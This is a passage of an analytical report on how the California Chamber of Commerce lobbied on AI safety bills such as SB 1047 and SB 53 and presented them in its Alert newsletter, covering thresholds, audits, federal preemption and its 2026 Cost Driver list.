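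Newsom agreed with the chamber about thresholds. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security," since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. But he did not agree that the matter should be left to the federal government. In his veto message, which CalChamber reprinted at length, he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" and that the state cannot wait for a catastrophe before acting. The reprinted passages do not mention liability or open-source release, the subjects the chamber had put most of its effort into.

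In the same January document, the chamber said SB 1047 was "broken at its core" and could not be fixed by amendment. It said it could support safety frameworks based on best practices, as long as they did not regulate the models themselves. SB 53 came fairly close to that kind of framework.

### A softer line on SB 53

The chamber took no position on the first version of SB 53, which protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. In June 2025 a group of experts that Newsom had convened after the veto published its recommendations, and Wiener added rules on disclosure and incident reporting to the bill. On July 16 Daylami told the Assembly privacy committee that the chamber would oppose the bill unless he amended it. She thanked Wiener's staff for contacting the chamber before he introduced the bill, and said she saw room for agreement, according to the CalMatters transcript.

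She asked for simpler definitions, enforcement focused on serious violations, and a right to cure violations. The coalition letter quoted in *SB 53*, an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for the July hearing, specified a cure period of at least 60 days.

Daylami also warned that detailed disclosures would help attackers, and compared them to a bank posting a plan of its security cameras online. Newsom's experts had advised care with details of specific weaknesses too. But the bill already let companies black out trade secrets and cybersecurity information, as Daylami acknowledged in the letter when asking for wider exceptions, so they would not have had to publish the equivalent of the camera plan.

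The text changed a great deal before the Legislature passed it in September:

| What the chamber wanted in July | What the September text did |
|---|---|
| Coverage based on a model's risk, not the developer's size | Raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million |
| No outside audits | Dropped them |
| At least 60 days to correct violations | Gave no such period, but cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million |
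| Simpler definitions | Merged "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk" and narrowed what counts as an incident |
| Less detailed disclosure | Simplified the published documents and kept assessments of internal use confidential |
| Limits on the attorney general's power to redefine who is covered | Replaced that power with yearly advice to the Legislature from the technology department |
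| Whistleblower protection for contractors without defining them as employees | Removed contractors from the protections |
| More time to investigate incidents | Kept the 15 days but let developers amend their reports |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns, but that doesn't show that the chamber caused them. TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association signed the September letter with the chamber, and other groups opposed the bill separately. Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. The chamber ended up with less on the right to cure than it had in July, when the committee added a 30-day grace period for minor, unknowing violations that was absent from the September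 text.

The chamber's last recorded position was still "oppose unless amended." In its September letter, it thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" but called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive. It also asked him to state that developers were not responsible for models that unrelated companies had substantially modified, the remaining part of its 2024 argument about liability. Its objection to the whistleblower protections had grown. In July the coalition asked for safeguards against abuse of them and suggested that the bill use a separate term to cover both employees and contractors, rather than define contractors as employees. In September, after the bill had dropped contractors, the coalition argued that existing law made special protections for the AI industry unnecessary. Existing law mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and Newsom's experts had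 suggested considering wider protection because a dangerous decision at an AI company may not break any law.

The bill passed the Assembly 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on September 29, a year to the day after the veto, as the Office of the Governor of California (2025) announced.

### Computing power, revenue and risk

In both years the chamber argued that size is a poor measure of danger. Daylami told the committee in 2025 that small companies could build on models as capable, and possibly as risky, as those of large developers. The coalition cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as an example. Newsom's experts also cited DeepSeek and cautioned against tests based on a developer's size. They thought computing power might work best as a first filter for picking out companies to study more closely.

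This was the chamber's best-supported argument, but the chamber was less clear about what lawmakers should do instead. A law based on risk would have to cover some small developers, and in 2024 the chamber had warned about harm to startups. The law would also need a way to measure what a model can do. The coalition suggested waiting for national or international benchmarks, but it objected to letting the attorney general update the definition as the science changed. A capability test would also recreate the catch-22 that the chamber had identified in SB 1047 for any duties that begin before training. SB 53's main duties, however, apply at release, when developers can test the model.

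The higher revenue threshold did not address the argument, since it exempted more small companies from the main duties. The chamber pointed this out in September but overstated the exemption, because smaller companies that train frontier models must still publish basic information about them and report critical incidents.

The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection partly agreed with the chamber about computing power. In 2024 they wrote that a model trained with a tenth of the computing power in SB 1047's threshold might one day be able to cause critical harm. In 2025 they added that more efficient training may reduce the computing power needed to make a dangerous model. Under SB 53, models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations are not "frontier models", however capable they are, so developers do not have to publish risk assessments for them.

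That weakness comes from the computing threshold rather than the revenue test. The July 2025 version of SB 53 covered every foundation model, meaning a broadly trained, general-purpose model, from any developer above its thresholds. The chamber and TechNet both complained that this was too broad, and the September text excluded models below 10^26 operations. The July version would have covered a dangerous model below that line if its developer was above the thresholds. California's technology department must send the Legislature its first advice on the definitions by January 1, 2027, and can recommend measures other than computing power.

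New York has since adopted a revenue test too. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, noted in October that New York's RAISE Act resembled the final SB 53 and might be changed to match it more closely before the governor signed the act. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the law will apply to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, down from $10 million in the bill that legislators passed. Companies will still face different deadlines in the two states, because New York will require incident reports within 72 hours.

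### Outside audits

The July 2025 amendments to SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits from 2030. Daylami said the chamber was "heavily concerned" about them, and not only because of the cost. Nobody understood the technology better than the developers, she argued, so a "cottage industry" of auditors would not make anyone safer. (Against AB 1018 she had relied more on the shortage of auditors.)

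The committee's staff had already argued the opposite in their analysis for the hearing, writing that teachers do not let students grade their own exams and expect honesty. Their concern was incentives. Developers may well know their models best, as Daylami argued, and still have reasons to play down a problem. The audits would mainly have checked whether a company followed its own published protocol, which takes less expertise than writing one. Newsom's experts, whom the coalition quoted on thresholds and disclosure, also favored independent evaluation, though they noted concerns that the field was immature and lacked standards.

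The committee's July analysis treated audits as a major difference between New York's bill and SB 53. Daylami said the version New York had passed did not require them, and she appears to have been right. The committee left the point out of its September comparison, and the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes a July 2026 Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Those audits start in 2028, so there are no results yet to test Daylami's claim that outside auditors add nothing to safety.

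## What did Barrera and the Alert tell members and the public?

CalChamber reports on AI bills to its members and the public in its newsletter, *Alert*. According to the masthead of the April 5, 2024 issue (CalChamber, 2024), Jennifer Barrera is the publisher, the newsletter comes out weekly for most of the legislative session, and members pay the $50 subscription through their dues. Anyone who credits *Alert* may reprint its articles, so the chamber's account of a bill can reach people who aren't members.

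### How *Alert* reports a bill

The April 2024 article on SB 1047 is typical. CalChamber put its position in the headline, "CalChamber-Opposed AI Regulation Bill Passes Judiciary Committee." In the first sentence, it stated as fact that the bill "creates confusing and infeasible requirements." The rest summarized the chamber's letter to legislators, listing four objections in bullet points, and ended by naming Ronak Daylami as the staff contact. For bills it supports, the chamber writes "CalChamber-Sponsored" or "CalChamber Urges Governor to Sign."

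This article makes clear which side the chamber is on and whom to call, but it doesn't report how many senators voted for the bill, why they did, or how Senator Scott Wiener defended it.

### The article of August 9, 2024

Four months later, while SB 1047 was on the Assembly Appropriations Committee's suspense file, *Alert* ran an article headed "CalChamber, Tech Experts, Leading Calif. Democrat Oppose AI Bill." CalChamber based the article on three documents.

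The first was a commentary in *Fortune* by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. Li argued that developers cannot predict every use of their models and would pull back if the law punished them for failing to. She also thought a shutdown requirement would discourage people from building on open models, which would hurt universities most. The second was a letter to Wiener from Representative Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. She wrote that the bill relied on federal guidance that did not yet exist, and that it was skewed toward hypothetical dangers and neglected present ones such as discrimination and deepfakes. The third was a statement by AI researchers at seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California, who called AI risk forecasting unscientific. The signers from Stanford and USC were all postdocs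 and graduate students.

The article named no supporter of the bill, though four well-known professors had written to the governor and legislative leaders in favor of it on August 7, the date of Lofgren's letter. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation." Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. Lawrence Lessig is a leading scholar of internet law. Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook and teaches at Berkeley, one of the campuses whose researchers *Alert* cited against the bill.

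TIME reported on the professors' letter and noted that Li's new company had received money from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm campaigning against SB 1047. *Alert* presented her only as a professor. Readers who were asked to trust her as an expert had reason to want to know about the funding, though it does not make her arguments wrong.

Parts of the article were also out of date. It repeated from April, almost word for word, that developers must make a "positive safety determination" before training a model, but that determination was the basis of an exemption that the Assembly privacy committee's amendments had deleted in June. Li's worry about shutdowns was also largely outdated, because developers no longer had to be able to shut down copies outside their control. Wiener (2024) made this point to Lofgren on August 11 in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate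 Bill 1047*. Lofgren and Li's broader concern, that liability would discourage open release, still applied.

Bengio (2024) answered Li in *Fortune* on August 15, calling the bill a "light touch" first step. This headline appealed to the authority of experts when experts were divided on the bill, though a lobbying group's newsletter does not have to give both sides.

### Federal rules in place of a "patchwork"

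CalChamber's longest-standing alternative to state AI bills is a federal law. On November 29, 2023, it joined the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and business groups from more than two dozen states in an open letter to state leaders. *Coalition Letter Artificial Intelligence States* (2023) warned that a "patchwork" of state rules would make compliance complex, especially for small businesses, and asked the federal government to take the lead. It said states should first study whether existing law had gaps, use AI in their own agencies, and support computer science education. *Alert* summarized the letter approvingly in *Federal Framework, Not Patchwork of State Rules, Best Way to Foster AI*. The signers did not say what the federal rules should contain, or what a state should do if it found a gap before Congress acted.

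Wiener replied that Congress does not act. He told Lofgren that, apart from banning TikTok, it had passed no major technology law since the age of floppy disks, and that California had stepped in with its own laws on privacy and net neutrality. Bengio and his co-signers would also have preferred federal regulation, but described Congress as gridlocked.

In its January 2025 policy paper, CalChamber dismissed comparisons with privacy and social media as "false equivalencies." It argued that AI safety was a global issue and that the federal government was already working on it. As evidence, it cited President Biden's executive order, the voluntary commitments companies had made to the White House, and new standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). None of these was a statute, and President Trump revoked Biden's order that month.

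Three years after the coalition letter, Congress has still not passed a law that preempts, or overrides, state AI rules. Trump has taken up the chambers' word. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, quotes his call in November 2025 for one standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes." As Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts, his administration has since tried three routes:

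- An executive order in December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and cut states with "onerous" ones off from some broadband money.
- In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard."
- In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules can implicitly override laws like Colorado's 2024 AI act.

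Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft in June that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their narrower FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would stop states from putting new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed leaving states more power through "floor preemption," under which stricter state laws would survive. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found that members were more willing to regulate but that progress might be slow. Democrats take over the House in January.

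The chamber's complaint about inconsistent rules is fair, because companies already face different reporting deadlines in California and New York. But a national law might not be the lighter one its members expect. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and Daylami had fought audits in Sacramento. If the federal law set only a minimum standard, known as floor preemption, California could keep any stricter rules, and much of the inconsistency would remain.

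### The bill the chamber sponsored

The coalition letter had encouraged states to support computer science education, and in 2024 the chamber sponsored AB 2876, Assemblymember Marc Berman's bill on AI literacy. The bill passed its first committee unanimously in April, and *Alert* put it on the front page. Government Technology reported that Daylami defined AI literacy as understanding how AI works and how to use it, including its limits and the ethical questions it raises. Governor Newsom approved the bill on September 29, 2024, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2876* (2024), and vetoed SB 1047 the same day.

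Berman and the chamber described the new law, AB 2876, differently. CalChamber (2024) told readers that the Instructional Quality Commission, which recommends curricula to the State Board of Education, must "consider" adding AI and media literacy to English language arts. The Office of Assemblymember Marc Berman (2024) said that the law "directs" the commission to add AI literacy to mathematics, science and history-social science, and only media literacy to English. In both accounts, the commission does the work when it next revises the materials, and businesses have nothing to comply with. AB 2876 is good evidence that the chamber wants people to learn about AI, but it doesn't show which rules for companies the chamber would accept.

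### Regulating uses and not the technology

For rules that bind companies, the chamber favors what it calls a "risk-based" approach. In the January 2025 paper, it wrote that the law should require certain best practices, prohibit certain applications and punish bad actors, without regulating how companies develop AI. If someone used a general-purpose model to help design a pathogen, the state would prosecute that person under the chamber's approach. Under SB 1047, the state could also have asked whether the developer had taken reasonable precautions.

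To turn the paper's proposals into a statute, legislators would have to list the uses risky enough to restrict, decide which practices are "best" and who must follow them, and give an agency the means to find violations. The paper doesn't name any use it would prohibit or any practice it would require. It proposes building on NIST's safety standards but would also accept voluntary commitments instead of a bill, which leaves open whether anyone would have to follow the standards. Punishing bad actors would add little, because the chamber says in the same paper that existing law already holds them accountable. Punishment is also a poor defense against the worst harms, since prosecution comes after the attack and someone planning mass murder may not fear it.

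The line between a use and "the technology itself" is unclear too. In August 2024, CalChamber objected to a bill that would have required permission before companies trained AI on the personal information of children under 16. It argued that the bill regulated the technology by limiting the data that goes into a model. By that reasoning, even a privacy rule for training data would break the chamber's principle.

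Bauer-Kahan's bills on automated decisions regulated uses of AI, and the chamber opposed them as too broad. That is consistent with wanting rules only for high-risk uses. But the narrower scope Daylami proposed in 2025 depended on how automated the software was, not on how much harm it could do.

### "Keep California Leading the AI Race"

On August 25, 2025, about three weeks before the session ended, CalChamber (2025) launched a public campaign under this name, with digital advertisements and videos online and in public places. The announcement named no bill, though SB 53, SB 7 and AB 1018 were awaiting final votes. Barrera warned against "uneven, only-in-California regulations," and the chamber said that too many hurdles could lead companies to expand elsewhere, costing the state's economy billions of dollars.

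Two days later Barrera spoke at a Politico policy summit in Sacramento. CalChamber's *Barrera* (2025) quotes her as saying that "laws need to be flexible" and that California's approach should be "data driven and evidence based." Her call for flexibility is hard to reconcile with the chamber's other requests. One way to make a law flexible is to set a general standard, such as reasonable care, which the chamber had called too vague in SB 1047. Another is to let officials update the law's definitions, which the chamber's coalition had opposed in SB 53 in July 2025.

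Newsom signed SB 53 five weeks after the campaign began. He presented it in much the same terms as the chamber's advertisements, in a release titled *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

### What the campaign's figures measure

The chamber supported its message with figures from several sources. It said California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, a number Newsom had used in his SB 1047 veto message eleven months earlier. The chamber did not say who ranked the companies or how. Its January 2025 paper had given the number as 35, a few lines before quoting Newsom's figure of 32.

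The employment figures came from Encina Advisors, a consulting firm. It counted 111,259 jobs at 3,496 workplaces in "a specific AI-related sector" in 2023, with $24 billion in wages and about $1.86 billion in state income tax. The wage total is consistent with the average wage of $215,968. But *Alert* did not explain which businesses the sector includes, and the count depends on that. The jobs make up less than 1 percent of private employment in the state, though they pay far more than most.

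The largest number, $542.5 billion, covers the whole technology sector, not just AI. *Alert* credited it to Digital Silk, a web design and marketing agency, and said it was about 16.7 percent of the state's output. That implies total output of about $3.25 trillion, but California's output in 2024 was about $4.1 trillion at current prices, which would make the share closer to 13 percent. The percentage may be based on an earlier year or on inflation-adjusted output, but *Alert* gave no year.

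The chamber also cited a *Washington Post* report that AI entrepreneurs had raised $74.6 billion in venture capital in the first half of 2025, more than triple the amount a year earlier. It put the figure right after a sentence about Bay Area startups, without saying how much of the money went to California.

Even if every figure is right, the figures show how much California would lose if AI companies left, but not how likely a given law is to make them leave. To show that, the chamber would need evidence such as companies' investment before and after a comparable law, or their spending in states with and without one, and it offered neither. The concentration of AI companies in California could even suggest that a new law is unlikely to drive them out, since they gathered there despite high costs and many state regulations. Newsom credited the state's universities and workforce for that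 concentration, and a company cannot easily take those with it.

Wiener had argued in 2024 that businesses made the same prediction about California's privacy law and that it essentially "proved false," since the state remained the center of the industry. That is also weak evidence, because growth might have been faster without the law. He made a better point at the June hearing, when he said that a company could not escape SB 1047 by moving its offices. The chamber's milder claim, that companies might put their next expansion elsewhere, is harder to rule out.

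### Claims of success

The chamber also tells members what its lobbying has achieved. After the suspense file hearings of August 2024, Ben Golombek, its policy chief, called the results "a very good day for California's business community" and said that the chamber's "big wins" included stopping or weakening AI bills. Its list of wins included the bill on children's data and one that would have made platforms remove certain information from users' posts. Further down, the same article listed two AI bills that had advanced despite the chamber's opposition, SB 1047 and AB 3211 (on watermarks for AI-generated content). The bills on the list of wins did stall or change, but appropriations committees also weigh costs to the state and seldom explain their decisions, so Golombek's claim of credit is hard to check.

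In September 2025, CalChamber (2025) announced that lawmakers had "rejected almost all Cost Driver bills." "Rejected" is too strong for at least one of them, AB 1018, which Bauer-Kahan had postponed a few days earlier and brought back the next summer.

### Five AI bills on the 2026 list

On April 6, 2026, CalChamber (2026) added five AI bills to its list of Cost Drivers under the headline "Costly Anti-AI Proposals Added to CalChamber's Affordability Agenda." Barrera said that the bills "take the wrong approach toward the development and use of artificial intelligence" and would weaken industries that bring in billions of dollars in taxes. The chamber had said in March that it chooses Cost Drivers by their economic impact and the costs that would reach Californians (CalChamber, 2026). It gave no cost estimate for any of the five bills in its April statement.

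The outcomes come from CalChamber's *2026 Cost Drivers* (2026).

| Bill | The chamber's objection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AB 2027 (Ward) | Barriers to creating or improving workplace technology | Held in Assembly Appropriations, May 14 |
| SB 1011 (McNerney) | Burdens on utilities' automated decision systems | Moved to the Senate inactive file, May 28 |
| AB 2575 (Ortega) | Disclosure and liability rules for AI in health care | Vetoed |
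| AB 1979 (Bonta) | Limits on AI in health care | Amended July 2, chamber neutral, signed |
| SB 951 (Reyes) | Wider notices of staff cuts caused by technology | Amended August 21, chamber still opposed, signed |

Three of the five bills failed, and Newsom signed the other two after amendments that led the chamber to drop the Cost Driver label. The chamber did not get everything it wanted on SB 951, which still requires notices, though fewer than the original bill would have.

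The chamber described the original version of AB 1979 more broadly after amendments narrowed the bill. In April, it said the bill sought to ban AI tools for health care work "involving professional judgment." In July, after the amendments, CalChamber's *Chamber Efforts Yield Success on Cost Drivers* (2026) told members that the original bill "would have banned the use of artificial intelligence tools in health care."
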